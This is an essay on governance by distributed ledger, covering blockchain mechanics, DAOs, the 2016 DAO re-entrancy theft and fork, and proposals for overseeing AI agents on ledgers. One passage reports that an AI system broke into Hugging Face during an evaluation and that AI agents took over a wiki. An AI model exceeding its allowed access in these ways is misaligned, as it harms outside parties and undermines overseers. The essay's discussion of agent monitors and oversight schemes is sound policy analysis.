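# What past attempts to govern through distributed ledgers teach about AI oversight

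## How governing by distributed ledger works

A distributed ledger is a record that many computers keep matching copies of and add to by an agreed procedure. The most common kind is the blockchain, which groups entries into blocks and links each block to the one before it. Bitcoin, the first widely used blockchain, has recorded payments in a digital currency since 2009. Later ledgers can also run programs, and since 2016 investors, companies, markets and financial regulators have tried to use ledgers to hold an organisation's rules, count its votes and carry out its decisions. Some people now propose overseeing AI systems the same way.

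An ordinary ledger has an owner. A bank's customers trust the bank to back up its books, enter every valid payment and leave old entries alone. A distributed ledger is an attempt to provide the same service without an owner, and most of its machinery exists to stop participants from changing the record when nobody is in charge of it.

### Why old entries are hard to alter

Distributed ledgers rely partly on hash functions, which turn any piece of data into a short string of fixed length. *Blockchain Technology Overview* (Yaga, Mell and colleagues, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), illustrates this with SHA-256, the function that Bitcoin uses. The hash of the text "1" begins 6b86b273 and the hash of "2" begins d4735e3a, with no visible similarity between the two strings. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from a hash to the data, or to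 find two pieces of data with the same hash. Finding such a pair by trial would take about 2^128 attempts, or about 36 trillion years for the whole Bitcoin network at its 2015 speed.

Each block consists of data (the entries) and a header. Writing H for the hash function, the header of block n contains, among other things:

H(data of block n) and H(header of block n−1)

If someone edits a payment in block 100, the data no longer match the hash in that block's header. Correcting the header changes the header's own hash, which no longer matches the copy stored in block 101. Correcting block 101 breaks block 102, and so on up to the newest block. Anyone with a copy of the ledger can find the break by recomputing the hashes.

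This makes tampering visible but does not prevent it, because someone with a computer can quickly recalculate a long chain of plain hashes and present the result as the true record. The participants therefore need a procedure, called a consensus mechanism, for deciding who adds the next block and which version counts. *Bitcoin* (Nakamoto, 2008), the pseudonymous paper behind the currency, proposed making every block require a lot of computation. Under this "proof of work", a computer may add a block only after it finds a number that, combined with the rest of the header, gives a hash below a set target, which in practice means a hash with many leading zeros. The only known way to find that number is by guessing.

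Yaga and colleagues ran a small version of the search on an old computer. Finding a number whose hash began with six zeros took 10,730,896 guesses and 54 seconds. Requiring a seventh zero makes the search sixteen times longer on average, but their run was unlucky and took 934,224,175 guesses, or an hour and eighteen minutes. Checking the answer takes a single hash. Bitcoin resets the difficulty every 2,016 blocks so that the network finds a block about every ten minutes, and whoever finds a block earns new coins and fees.

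Two computers sometimes find a block at nearly the same time, and for a while two versions of the ledger exist. Participants then adopt the chain with the most computational work behind it, usually the longer one, and entries from the losing block go back into the queue. A payment can therefore be undone, so merchants usually wait for several more blocks before they treat it as settled.

The same rule protects old entries. The *Ethereum Whitepaper* (Buterin, 2014), the founding document of the ledger Ethereum, describes how a buyer might try to defraud a merchant. The buyer pays 100 bitcoins in block 270,000 and receives the goods once the chain has reached block 270,005 and the merchant regards the payment as final. He then tries to replace the payment with one to himself. To do this, he must redo block 270,000 and every block after it while everyone else keeps extending the original chain.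 If his share of the computing power is q and he starts z blocks behind, his chance of ever catching up is (q/(1−q))^z. With 10% of the power and six blocks to make up, that is about two in a million. With 30% it is roughly one in 160, and with more than half he eventually succeeds, which is why people call this a 51% attack.

In 2022 Ethereum replaced proof of work with "proof of stake", in which participants lock up currency as a deposit and the software chooses who proposes each block in proportion to their deposits. Someone with 42% of the deposits proposes about 42% of the blocks. The software can confiscate the deposit of a participant who cheats. The price of the currency, rather than the price of computing, now makes the ledger hard to rewrite.

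Both methods suit ledgers that anyone may join, which engineers call permissionless. In a permissioned ledger, an owner or a consortium decides who may add blocks. The members know and can sue each other, so they use procedures that cost less to run, but the consortium can also replace any number of blocks. Yaga and colleagues therefore call blockchains tamper-evident and tamper-resistant rather than using the common word "immutable." Even on a permissionless ledger, the participants can agree to run software with new rules. If the old software rejects blocks produced by the new software, the change is called a hard fork, and the ledger splits in two unless every participant adopts it.

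Users add a digital signature to each ledger entry with a private key, which is a secret number, and anybody can check the signature with the matching public key. The software treats whoever can sign with a key as the owner of the assets it controls. A user who loses the key can no longer use those assets, and a thief who copies it can spend them.

### A club treasury on a ledger

A smart contract is a program stored on a ledger that runs automatically once its conditions hold. The computer scientist Nick Szabo defined the term in 1994, long before any ledger could run one. The computers that maintain the ledger repeat the calculation and accept a block only if they get the same result. This repetition is expensive, so users of open ledgers pay a fee that rises with the length of the calculation, and heavy computing usually happens off the ledger.

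Take a rowing club with nine members, who put 900 coins into a smart contract. Buterin's white paper outlines a program that would serve them, with three kinds of message:

1. Register a proposal. A member sends "proposal 7: pay 300 coins to the boatbuilder's account".
2. Vote. Members who agree send a signed vote for proposal 7, and the contract notes who has voted.
3. Finalise. Someone asks the contract to carry out proposal 7. If at least six of the nine have voted for it, the contract subtracts 300 from the club's balance and adds 300 to the boatbuilder's. If not, nothing changes.

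A club that keeps its money in a program on a distributed ledger has no treasurer. Nobody can make a payment without the votes, and once the votes are in, nobody can delay or stop it unless the program allows that. Code on a ledger is in principle fixed, but members can vote to change the program if its developers split it into several contracts and store the address of the current version in a slot that a two-thirds vote can overwrite.

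The club is now a small decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), a body whose funds and rules sit in smart contracts and whose members change them by voting. *Decentralized Autonomous Organization* (Hassan and De Filippi, 2021) traces the idea to online discussions in 2013 about companies that would run as software. It also notes that people who use the term have never agreed whether "autonomous" means free of all human involvement or only independent of any small group. The first DAO to attract wide attention was a 2016 venture capital fund confusingly named The DAO.

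A rule of one vote per member is harder to enforce on an open ledger than in a physical club, because anyone can create as many accounts as they like. If a contract counts accounts, one person can vote a hundred times. Buterin wrote that the group itself would have to enforce the limit of one membership each, and offered counting shares as an alternative. Most DAOs now count shares using governance tokens, tradable units that usually carry one vote each. If the rowing club issues 90 tokens and one person acquires 60, that person can pass any proposal alone, even if they don't row. Some designs also let holders delegate their votes to someone else, who may delegate them again.

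Now suppose the members want to pay the boatbuilder only after the boat is sound. The contract can read only what is on the ledger, so someone or something has to record the boat's condition there. A source that reports facts about the outside world to a smart contract is called an oracle. It can be a club official, a sensor or a company that publishes share prices. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes a common arrangement in which a committee of computers fetches the same figure independently and a program discards the outliers. Buterin's paper mentions another, in which many people submit a value and those whose answers fall between the 25th and 75th percentiles earn a token, in the hope that the truth is the easiest answer for strangers to agree on.

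A ledger can protect a report from later change but cannot verify that the report was true. Engineers call this the oracle problem, after the oracles that supply a ledger with outside data. As Allen and colleagues explain, an oracle can prove that a rainfall figure came from a particular weather website, but the figure may still be wrong.

### What its advocates promise

Stan Larimer, an advocate of the forerunners of DAOs, called them "incorruptible" in 2013 and said they would run "without any human involvement", on bylaws that anyone could audit. In the passages that Hassan and De Filippi quote, he added that they needed no regulation: "you don't want to regulate them, and happily you can't". Other Internet's *Crypto's Three-Body Problem* describes building incorruptible institutions as the original purpose of the whole crypto movement.

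The argument for governing by distributed ledger has three parts. First, not even an official can make an exception to the rules, because the computers all run the same code and discard any result that departs from it. Second, nobody can rewrite the records, because a forger would have to outspend the rest of the network. Third, members don't have to trust whoever keeps the records, because anyone can download the ledger and check the calculations from the first block onwards.

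Buterin, Yoav Weiss and Marissa Posner restated the case in November 2025 in *The Trustless Manifesto*, which supporters sign through a smart contract. They want systems whose fairness will "depend only on math and consensus, never on the goodwill of intermediaries", as quoted by vrypan (2025), a blogger who signed it. Blockworks' *Ethereum's 'Trustless Manifesto' and the return to first principles* lists its three laws: no critical secrets, no indispensable intermediaries and no unverifiable outcomes. The manifesto's cautionary example is email, an open system in which spam filters and blocklists have made it nearly impossible for ordinary people to run their own servers.

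Some advocates go further and hold that "code is law," meaning that anything a smart contract permits is legitimate, even if its programmers didn't intend it. On this view, a member who finds a flaw in the rowing club's program and uses it to empty the treasury has broken no rule, because the program is the club's only rule.

### Six steps in any such scheme

A treasury vote is a simple case, since the money and the votes are both on the ledger. Most things people want to govern are not. Any scheme for governing them, with or without a ledger, needs a way to identify the thing governed, report facts about it, apply the rule, enforce the result, hear appeals and change the rule when it no longer suits. Crop insurance, another of Buterin's examples, needs all six. A farmer in Iowa buys a contract that pays out when rainfall is low.

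| Step | An ordinary insurer | A smart contract |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the thing governed | A clerk checks the farmer's name and the deed to the field | The farmer signs with a private key |
| Report facts about it | An adjuster visits, or the insurer consults weather records | An oracle posts the season's rainfall |
| Apply the rule | A claims officer reads the policy | The contract compares the rainfall with a number in its code |
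| Enforce the result | The insurer pays, or a court makes it pay | The contract releases money that it already holds |
| Hear appeals | A complaints office, then a court | Nobody, unless the authors gave a panel or a vote power over the payment |
| Change the rule | The insurer rewrites the policy at renewal | Nobody, or the token holders, if the authors left the code replaceable |

Applying the rule is the only step the ledger performs entirely by itself. Identification depends on something outside it. A valid signature shows that the signer has a certain key but, as Yaga and colleagues stress, nothing in a typical blockchain connects the key to a person, let alone to a field. The oracle supplies the reports. Enforcement works well when the thing at stake is itself an entry on the ledger, as the insurance money is. A contract can record that a tractor should be repossessed, but a person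 has to repossess it.

Appeals and rule changes conflict with the promise of fixed rules. A panel that can reverse a wrong payment can also reverse a right one, so the farmer must trust the officials on it. Token holders who can correct a bad threshold can also set a worse one. The designer can leave out both powers, but then nobody can fix a mistake in the contract's code.

### Evidence logs and automated administration

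A scheme does not have to put all six steps on the ledger. Allen and colleagues describe a blockchain as fundamentally a public bulletin board where people can add messages but not remove them. It becomes a computer only when its software also treats the messages as instructions to a program. A blockchain used as a bulletin board supports quite different kinds of governance from one used as a computer.

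An evidence log uses the bulletin board alone. It only keeps records for others to check, while people and institutions outside the ledger judge the facts, impose penalties and hear complaints. The idea is older than Bitcoin. A 1991 scheme chained signed documents together so that anyone could show that none had changed. If an entry in an evidence log is wrong, the keeper adds a correction and leaves the original visible. According to a NIST workshop paper (2026), organisations have adopted or tried private ledgers for purposes that include protecting the integrity of records, tracing the provenance of goods in supply chains and auditing transactions.

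Automated administration also uses the program. Smart contracts apply the rules, count the votes and impose the penalties, and the outcome takes effect without a further human decision. The rowing club's treasury is an example. If the club instead kept its money at a bank, had a treasurer make the payments and only posted the minutes and votes to a ledger, it would have an evidence log.

The difference is clearest when a report is false. Suppose a rain gauge jams and the oracle reports a drought that didn't happen. An evidence log records the figure with the signature of whoever reported it, and the insurer can dispute it before paying. Under automated administration, the contract pays the farmer immediately, and the insurer has to recover the money from the farmer unless the contract includes a way to reverse the payment.

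## Proposals to run AI oversight on a ledger

The main proposals for overseeing AI with a ledger concern AI agents, programs that use an AI model to pursue a goal over many steps, for instance by browsing websites, writing code or spending money. An agent already works through computer accounts, so it can use a private key to sign what it does, as a person can.

Four proposals differ in how much they rely on a ledger. ETHOS would put almost every step of oversight on one. AAGATE is a control system for a company's own agents that can copy some of its records to a ledger. ERC-8004 is a draft standard for public registers of agents. Proof-of-Control is a standard for evidence about what agents have done, and it may not need a ledger.

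### ETHOS from registration to appeal

In *Decentralized Governance of AI Agents*, Chaffer, von Goins and colleagues (2024) propose the Ethical Technology and Holistic Oversight System (ETHOS), the most ambitious of the four proposals. They had designed the system but not piloted it. They object that ordinary regulation concentrates power in a few hands. Industry may capture a central regulator, one failure there can disable the whole system, and the people the rules affect may get no say.

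Suppose a developer wants to deploy an agent that diagnoses patients in a remote clinic, one of the paper's examples. The developer first enters the agent in a global registry. The agent receives an ID, which Chaffer and colleagues compare to a passport, and the ID links to its risk tier, performance record and audit results.

The agent must then show that it is the registered one. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), a later proposal for agent identity, has the agent sign a new message from the clinic. An impostor who has only copied the ID cannot do this.

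An agent's signatures remain valid even if an attacker has slipped it new instructions. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of standards for identifying agents, calls it a "category error" to infer that an agent's behaviour is sound because the cryptography is correct. ETHOS would add attestation, in which secure hardware signs a statement about what the agent ran and did, but this would not show that the behaviour was sound either.

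Chaffer and colleagues next sort agents into four tiers modelled on the EU's AI Act. An agent's tier depends on its autonomy, the complexity of its decisions, its ability to adapt and the scale of its possible effects.

| Tier | Examples | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Warfare agents, mass surveillance, manipulative systems | Complete ban, with severe penalties |
| High | Medical diagnosis, judicial AI, financial management | Strict oversight, audits, continuous monitoring |
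| Moderate | Workplace tools, educational AI, customer service | Disclosure to users, privacy compliance, bias checks |
| Minimal | Personal assistants, smart devices, recreational AI | Self-certification and basic compliance |

The clinic's agent belongs in the high tier. The authors admit that the tiers are coarse, because many agents mix routine and risky work. For example, they put personal assistants in the minimal tier but later recommend insurance in case an assistant makes a large financial transaction by mistake.

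Once the agent is at work, oracles gather task results, user feedback and measures of its effect on society from sensors, other software and people entering figures by hand. Several oracles compare their sources before posting anything. They might check the agent's report of how it allocated resources against a health service's delivery logs.

Validators then vote on whether to accept the data. Each validator deposits tokens, checks timestamps and other sources, and earns a reward for accurate work. Validators who approve false data lose tokens and may be temporarily banned. This incentive works only if the system can identify false data. ETHOS relies largely on majority agreement, and validators who all consult the clinic's own records can agree on the same mistake. A contract also needs numbers to compare, and an agent's effect on society, unlike diagnostic accuracy, is not easy to express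 as a number.

Smart contracts compare the accepted data with set benchmarks. Depending on the result, they can move the agent to another tier, impose a penalty, freeze its deployment, revoke the developer's credentials or refer the matter to a human. The agent's compliance certificates are "soulbound tokens", ledger entries that the holder cannot transfer, so a developer could not buy a clean record. Certifying bodies issue them when an agent meets a benchmark for, say, privacy or bias. If the agent later stops meeting the benchmark, a contract flags or revokes the token, and the developer must correct the fault before deploying the agent further.

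This would revoke the certificate of the clinic's agent very quickly. But the ledger does not control the computers the model runs on, so whoever operates them has to act on the revocation to stop the agent.

A DAO would set the benchmarks. Its members, including governments, developers, ethicists, auditors, civil society groups and users, would vote on compliance thresholds and on whether to approve high-risk agents or withdraw approval. ETHOS departs from the usual rule of one vote per token. Medical professionals might have more weight in votes on healthcare AI, and members with a good record of participation might also gain weight. Chaffer and colleagues give no formula for these weights. Somebody would have to decide who counts as a medical expert, which would give that person the sort of central power the scheme is meant to avoid.

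If the developer thinks a decision was wrong, it can file a dispute. Verifiers with good reputations examine the agent's recorded inputs, outputs and settings, and paid jurors from the general public decide the case. A contract then carries out the ruling, which might be compensation, a fine or a change to the agent's access to data.

Chaffer and colleagues argue that a permanent record would remove disputes about what happened. In their main example, an agent coordinating disaster relief sends supplies to large cities, where delivery is cheap, and neglects small communities that are hard to reach. The disagreement is over whether this is fair, and it could continue even if everyone accepted the log of deliveries.

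The record would be enormous. ETHOS would log every decision of every agent together with its inputs, and the paper lists medical records among these inputs. To protect patients, ETHOS would rely on encryption and zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the data behind it. Even encrypted, these files would be expensive to store on a ledger that many computers copy in full.

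ETHOS keeps some ordinary institutions. Developers and operators remain primarily responsible, high-risk agents must carry insurance, and specialised tribunals can hear disputes. The paper warns that some components may be incompatible, that countries may not agree on ethical principles, and that the tiers may not suit groups of agents working together. It suggests trying the plan first in one industry, such as finance.

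### Records without automatic penalties

*AAGATE* (Huang, Lambros and colleagues, 2025) describes software that a company runs alongside its AI agents. It includes three controls that don't need a ledger. All of an agent's dealings with outside websites and databases pass through one gateway, a second agent checks the first agent's plans for danger before the first carries them out, and a controlling program can cut the first agent off within milliseconds.

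The ledger is optional, and Huang and colleagues call it an ETHOS integration. If a company turns it on, a relay program copies each agent's registration to a public smart contract on the Polygon ledger. The relay also issues each agent a soulbound token containing its risk tier, a hash of its credentials and a running hash of its compliance record. The hashes let the company keep the documents private and later prove to an auditor that it has not altered them. The relay adds an entry whenever the company revises its policies or has a serious incident.

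A DAO must approve changes to an agent's risk level or permissions, although pilot projects that serve a single organisation may opt out. The emergency cut-off stays inside the company's system, which seems right because an agent that is leaking customer data has to be stopped at once, and a vote takes time.

Huang and colleagues call the public ledger "incorruptible". It would stop a company from quietly rewriting an incident report after posting it. But the company's own software determines which incidents are serious enough to post, so an outsider who finds no entry cannot tell whether an incident went unreported.

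*ERC-8004*, titled "Trustless Agents", is a proposed Ethereum standard. It describes three registries, which record agents' identities, their reputations among those who have dealt with them, and the results of independent checks, which it calls validation. Someone could look up an unfamiliar agent in all three before deciding whether to hire it. chuycepeda's personal newsletter, *Proof-enance*, still labelled the standard a draft in 2026. Developers can build on a draft, but its terms may change.

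One contributor to the standard's discussion forum wanted registry entries to distinguish "the check ran and failed" from "the check could not run", after their software had confused a broken connection with a real mismatch in the data. This difference matters for dangerous-capability tests, because an agent without a bad score may have passed the test or never taken it.

Proof-of-Control is the newest of the four. The Advanced AI Society, an industry association that promotes products of this kind, introduced version 0.1 on September 23, 2026. LF Decentralized Trust, the Linux Foundation's arm for ledgers and related technology, hosts it as a community lab. The society had joined that arm as an associate member in April, according to the Linux Foundation's *LF Decentralized Trust Announces 10 New Members* (2026).

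The launch notice, LF Decentralized Trust's *Who's Watching the Machines?* (2026), describes an open standard for evidence that an agent stayed within the controls it was given and that a known operator operated it. The evidence covers provenance, privacy, portability, authorization, identity and security. The agent's system would generate it as the agent works, in a form that buyers, insurers and regulators could all check.

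The notice does not mention a ledger. Roberts (2026), in *The AI industry 'hates crypto people'*, reports that Tricia Wang, who runs the society, has said verification would rely "in part" on tools from the crypto industry such as distributed ledgers and zero-knowledge proofs. According to *How Do You Prove an AI Agent Was Authorized to Act?*, a blog post by insumermodel, a vendor of authorization software, the standard ranks evidence as self-verifiable, independently verifiable or cryptographically verifiable. An ordinary digital signature can meet the highest of these descriptions. The public accounts suggest that a ledger is one permitted tool and give no sign that it is compulsory.

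This kind of evidence doesn't need a blockchain either. *AIVS* (2026), a working draft submitted to the internet standards body IETF, describes a log for AI agents that anyone can verify without one. The operator chains the log's rows by their hashes, signs a final hash covering the whole session, and packages the log with the public key and a small program for checking it.

As with any plain hash chain, the operator could rewrite the whole log and sign it again. To prevent this, someone else must already have a copy of the final hash. The operator could put that copy on a public ledger, but emailing it to a regulator would also work well.

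ETHOS is a plan for automated administration because its contracts change tiers, withdraw certificates and carry out verdicts. Judging by their public descriptions, ERC-8004 and Proof-of-Control are evidence logs, though Proof-of-Control might work without a distributed ledger. AAGATE is mostly an evidence log, but it becomes automated administration when a DAO must approve a change to an agent's permissions.

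### The case for a shared record

The best argument for all four is that outsiders now depend on what companies say about their own agents. If an agent moves money from a customer's account or changes a medical record, the customer usually cannot independently confirm what it did or whether it followed its instructions, because the operator owns the logs. LF Decentralized Trust calls this the "Verifiability Gap" and wants people to be able to trust the mechanism that produces the evidence instead of the operator's word.

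In Roberts's account, Wang says that people can currently rely either on companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic to contain their agents ("trust me, bro") or on an outside evaluator such as METR ("trust *those* bros"). She does not think humans can approve each action once agents carry out trillions of transactions. She expects that machines will have to check other machines, and she would rather no single company or evaluator controlled the checkers.

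Events in 2026 gave the argument some force. Tech Policy Press' *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* recounts that a system using OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation, and that Hugging Face contained the intrusion five days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. In *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, Moody (2026) writes that OpenAI's agents had taken over an old German-language wiki, and that OpenAI apparently knew this for months before disclosing it.

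These cases are better evidence that the problem exists than that a ledger would solve it. A shared log might have helped Hugging Face trace the intruder sooner if OpenAI's test system had recorded its outside connections there and Hugging Face could search them. The wiki case was a failure to disclose. A law requiring companies to report incidents promptly would address that even without a ledger, whereas a ledger alone would contain only what OpenAI chose to post.

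The case for a ledger is stronger where the parties will not accept the same record-keeper. Two governments that distrust each other might reject a registry run by either one, but accept one that neither can alter alone. Chaffer and colleagues propose something similar, a global registry that no single body dominates. The governments would still have to agree on what the registry should require, which Chaffer and colleagues expect to be hard.

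Many of the people making the case come from the crypto industry. Roberts acknowledges that the Advanced AI Society can look self-serving because its members include Chris Giancarlo, known as "Crypto Dad", who once headed the US derivatives regulator. He also points out that its advisory board includes the cryptographer Bruce Schneier and the technology writer Clay Shirky, who do not usually associate themselves with dubious projects.

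The 2026 survey by Allen and colleagues, from the research group IC3, found that decentralised governance has had no real adoption in the mainstream AI industry. There is therefore no direct record of how ETHOS or anything like it performs. Evidence has to come from other fields, where people have run ledger votes, oracles and automatic penalties for years with real money at stake.

### An example rule

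Applying that experience to AI takes a definite rule. The following one is hypothetical, and so are its numbers.

1. **Registration.** A developer enters each AI agent in a registry on a ledger, under an ID tied to a private key. The entry reads "active", and the agent receives a compliance token.
2. **Test.** A laboratory runs the agent through a named dangerous-capability test, which measures how well it can break into a simulated company network without help. The score runs from 0 to 100.
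3. **Report.** An oracle posts the score to a smart contract.
4. **Suspension.** If the score exceeds a threshold, initially 60, the contract changes the entry to "suspended" and revokes the token. Companies that host agents have agreed to refuse any agent with a suspended entry.
5. **Change of threshold.** Any holder of the scheme's governance token may propose a new threshold. Each token carries one vote, and the contract adopts the new number if most of the votes cast support it.
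6. **Appeal.** The developer may appeal to a panel of jurors, who receive a fee for each case. If most of them side with the developer, the contract restores the entry and the token.

An agent that scores 71 loses its active status as soon as the contract processes the report, and no official has to approve the suspension. If token holders had already raised the threshold to 75, the agent would have stayed active.

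The rule is simpler than ETHOS, but each part has a counterpart there.

| Part of the example rule | Counterpart in ETHOS | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Registry entry and key | Global registry and digital identity | ETHOS also links the ID to audits and performance records |
| Capability test | Compliance benchmarks and four risk tiers | ETHOS uses many measures, some hard to express as numbers |
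| Oracle's report | Several oracles, with validators who deposit tokens | In ETHOS a majority of validators must accept the data |
| Suspension by contract | Revocation of soulbound tokens and freezing of deployments | ETHOS can also impose other penalties or refer a case to a human |
| Token vote on the threshold | DAO vote on compliance thresholds | ETHOS would weight votes by expertise and reputation |
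| Paid jurors | Verifiers and crowdsourced jurors | ETHOS also allows specialised tribunals |

The voting rule is the largest departure. It follows the usual practice of DAOs, so their history applies directly to the example rule. It applies less directly to ETHOS, where buying tokens would not automatically give someone a reputation or a qualification such as a medical degree. The example rule also makes the contract's task easier by having it check a single number, while many real decisions about AI would depend on several kinds of evidence and on what an agent's users intend to do with it.

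## The DAO and the reversal of a theft the code allowed

The DAO was an investment fund that ran on Ethereum in 2016 and had no manager. That June, someone used a flaw in its program to take almost a third of its money. Five weeks later, most of the people who ran Ethereum's computers installed software that gave the money back. The reversal started a lasting dispute over whether a smart contract means what its code does or what its authors intended. The same dispute would arise over any AI rule that a program applies.

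### A fund without a manager

Slock.it, a German software company, launched The DAO, an investment fund, on April 30, 2016. For 28 days anyone could send in ether, Ethereum's currency, and receive tokens that carried votes and a share of future profits. The sale raised about 11.5 million ether, which was worth roughly $150 million and made up nearly 14% of all ether at the time. The fund had more than 11,000 investors a week before the sale closed, and later counts exceed 18,000. In mid-May the largest investor held under 4% of the tokens, and the top hundred together held about 46%.

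*Towards Enhanced Oversight of “Self-Governing” Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Minn, 2019) describes The DAO's design as an answer to the old problem of fund managers who know more than their investors and may use the investors' money for their own benefit. The DAO would replace the manager with majority votes and a program that paid out whatever the members approved. Any member could propose a project. Slock.it proposed a lock that Airbnb hosts could program to admit approved guests, and the investors would earn rent each time someone used it.

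Slock.it still gave a great deal of power to the "curators" it appointed, many of them associated with the Ethereum Foundation, which develops Ethereum. Members could vote only on proposals that the curators had approved, and the curators also decided whether a motion to remove a curator went to a vote. One curator announced that his criteria included his personal ethics. The voting system also discouraged opposition. Anyone who voted could not sell or withdraw their tokens until the vote ended, so a member who feared a bad investment was better off abstaining and staying free to leave.

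The fund's website explained all this in plain language, but its terms stated that the program on the ledger set out the whole agreement and that no other document could change it or add to it. Any description was only for educational purposes, and the program would prevail if the two conflicted.

### How one balance paid out many times

Suppose a shared pot holds 100 coins, of which 10 belong to an attacker. When a member asks to withdraw, the program takes three steps:

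1. Look up the member's balance.
2. Send the member that many coins.
3. Set the member's balance to zero.

This works for an ordinary member. But on Ethereum the recipient can be another smart contract, and a payment can trigger that contract's code before the sender's program continues. The attacker writes a contract that requests another withdrawal each time it is paid. The second request arrives while the first is still at step 2, so the recorded balance is still 10.

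| Request | Balance at step 1 | Coins sent at step 2 | Left in the pot |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 10 | 90 |
| Second, made before the first finishes | 10 | 10 | 80 |
| Third, made before the second finishes | 10 | 10 | 70 |
| Tenth, made before the ninth finishes | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The attacker's contract then stops requesting payment. The ten unfinished runs each reach step 3 and set the balance to zero, which should have happened after the first payment. Programmers call this flaw re-entrancy, because the caller enters the program again before the first run has ended. Swapping steps 2 and 3 fixes the flaw, because the balance is then already zero when the second request arrives, and the program pays nothing more.

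The flaw in The DAO was in its procedure for leaving. A member who disliked the majority's choices could "split" from the fund and move their share of the ether into a new fund with the same code, known as a child DAO. The program moved the ether and paid the member any rewards due before it cancelled the member's tokens. The rewards payment could trigger code in the member's own contract that requested the split again while the tokens were still valid. On June 17, 2016, an unknown attacker used repeated splits to move 3.6 million ether, then worth about $50 million, into a child DAO.

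In late May, before the attack, a group of researchers published several weaknesses in The DAO and asked for a moratorium. On June 9 the developer Peter Vessenes publicly described the re-entrancy bug, and three days later Stephan Tual of Slock.it announced that the fund's money was safe. Programmers had proposed fixes by June 14, but members had not yet approved them when the attack began. The required vote was meant to protect members from bad changes to the code, but it also delayed these fixes.

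The attacker couldn't spend the ether immediately because the code held a new fund's money for 28 days, and withdrawing it after that required another proposal with its own debating period. Meanwhile Griff Green, The DAO's community manager, organised volunteers who moved the remaining ether out before another thief could. They used the same flaw as the attacker, and the program processed their withdrawals in the same way.

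### The vote and the fork

Ethereum's users debated three options. They could do nothing and let the attacker collect the ether. They could adopt a "soft fork", a tightening of the rules that would make the computers adding blocks refuse any transaction from the affected accounts, freezing the ether without returning it. Or they could adopt a hard fork that moved the ether back. Developers prepared the soft fork first, but dropped it when researchers showed that an attacker could swamp the network with transactions that took a lot of computation to check and paid no fee.

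On July 15 a website opened a poll on the hard fork, weighted by how much ether each voter held. Anyone with ether could vote, whether or not they had invested in The DAO. Holders of 4.5 million of the 82 million ether in existence voted, a turnout of 5.5%, and the fork won 87% of the vote. A quarter of the votes in favour came from a single address, although support would still have been about 84% without it. The low turnout was the bigger weakness, since the holders of less than 5% of all ether had backed the change. Opponents also complained about the short notice, but supporters presented the poll as a mandate and went ahead with the fork within days.

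The hard fork took effect on July 20, at block 1,920,000. The new software contained a single exception to Ethereum's normal rules. At that block, it transferred the ether in The DAO and its child funds to a contract from which token holders could withdraw their share. Nobody holding the right private keys had signed this transfer, so the old software would have rejected it. The fork deleted no blocks and did not reverse anyone else's payments, although many accounts describe it as turning back the clock.

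Some participants kept running the old software, and their ledger, on which the attacker still had the ether, became Ethereum Classic. Anyone who had owned ether before the split owned the same amount on both ledgers. Until an upgrade in January 2017, a stranger could copy a payment from one ledger and repeat it on the other.

Ethereum Classic, whose users refused to alter the ledger for The DAO's investors, still operates in 2026. Far fewer computers secured it than secured Ethereum, so thieves could afford to gain most of its computing power and rewrite parts of its history in 2019 and 2020. The first attack caused about $1.1 million in losses, and the second round cost two exchanges about $5.6 million and $1.7 million.

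### The ether nobody collected

Most investors claimed their refunds easily. A few cases were harder to settle, and a small group that included Green took control of the leftover ether. A 2016 blog post had promised that anything unclaimed after January 31, 2017, would fund a nonprofit for smart contract security. According to DL News' *TheDAO returns with $220m to fund Ethereum security*, almost everyone had forgotten the promise when Fade, a pseudonymous researcher at the trading firm Wintermute, came across the post and proposed acting on it.

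By then about 75,000 ether remained, worth more than $220 million. On January 29, 2026, Green and others announced a fund that would deposit most of it in Ethereum's proof-of-stake system and spend the interest on security work. Gitcoin's *TheDAO Security Fund* puts the deposit at about 69,420 ether and the expected income at $8 million a year, and lists seven curators, including Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin. The original owners can still claim most of the money.

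The price of ether then fell, and by late November the 75,000 ether were worth $116 million, according to *Security Alliance's latest funding bids lag by 88% despite on-chain crime wave* (Harrison, 2026). The fund's second round of grants, open since September, required applicants to first raise a quarter of their budget from other donors. The Security Alliance, which helps victims of crypto thefts, had raised $206 towards a goal of $370,000 for its three projects when one of its contributors complained publicly.

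For almost ten years, a few keyholders looked after a fortune under a promise made in a blog post, and they appear to have neither stolen nor used it. No smart contract required any of this, so the arrangement relied on the personal trust that The DAO's designers had hoped to make unnecessary.

### Whether the withdrawal was theft

Those who thought the withdrawal should stand could point out that investors had agreed to terms that made the code the whole contract, and that the code had allowed the withdrawal. An open letter circulated the next day in which somebody claiming to be the attacker called the repeated split a feature of the program and threatened to sue anyone who took the ether away. Nobody ever confirmed who wrote it, but many people who disliked the attacker accepted the argument.

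They also worried that if Ethereum's users reversed one payment, governments and other victims would ask them to reverse more, and somebody would have to decide which requests deserved it. The first reversal gave little confidence that those decisions would be fair, because Slock.it's founders, the Ethereum Foundation and The DAO's largest investors all campaigned for the fork, and all had money or reputations at stake. Minn quotes a law firm's report that called the fork "a bail-out of The DAO".

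Supporters of the fork replied that no investor had agreed to let one member take everybody's money. Most investors could not read the code, and even the people who wrote and audited it had missed the bug, so it is hard to argue that investors had knowingly accepted the risk. The theft also threatened users who had never invested, because it gave one person more than 4% of all ether, and Ethereum's developers already planned to give influence over the ledger to people who deposited ether.

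"Code is law" also proved hard to apply consistently. The DAO's code allowed the withdrawal, but Ethereum's design also lets its users install different software. If whatever the system permits is legitimate, then the fork was legitimate too. The principle may require people to follow a program while they run it, but they remain free to stop running it.

Daniel Ferreira, a finance professor at the London School of Economics, takes the fork as the clearest evidence against the claim that a blockchain's records are permanent. He argues in *The Myths of Blockchain Governance* that records change when powerful participants agree to change them, so what matters is "who has the power to mutate them". In 2016 the core developers, led by Buterin, had that power, and their disapproval later helped to defeat another proposed change to Ethereum. This seems right, though the developers could not force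 anyone to follow them, and Ethereum Classic exists because some people didn't.

The terms didn't settle The DAO's legal position either. In July 2017 the US Securities and Exchange Commission concluded that its tokens were securities, which the law regulates regardless of what a project's website says about code. Courts later had to decide whether people who exploited or ran other smart contracts had broken the law.

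### Why no rule covers every case

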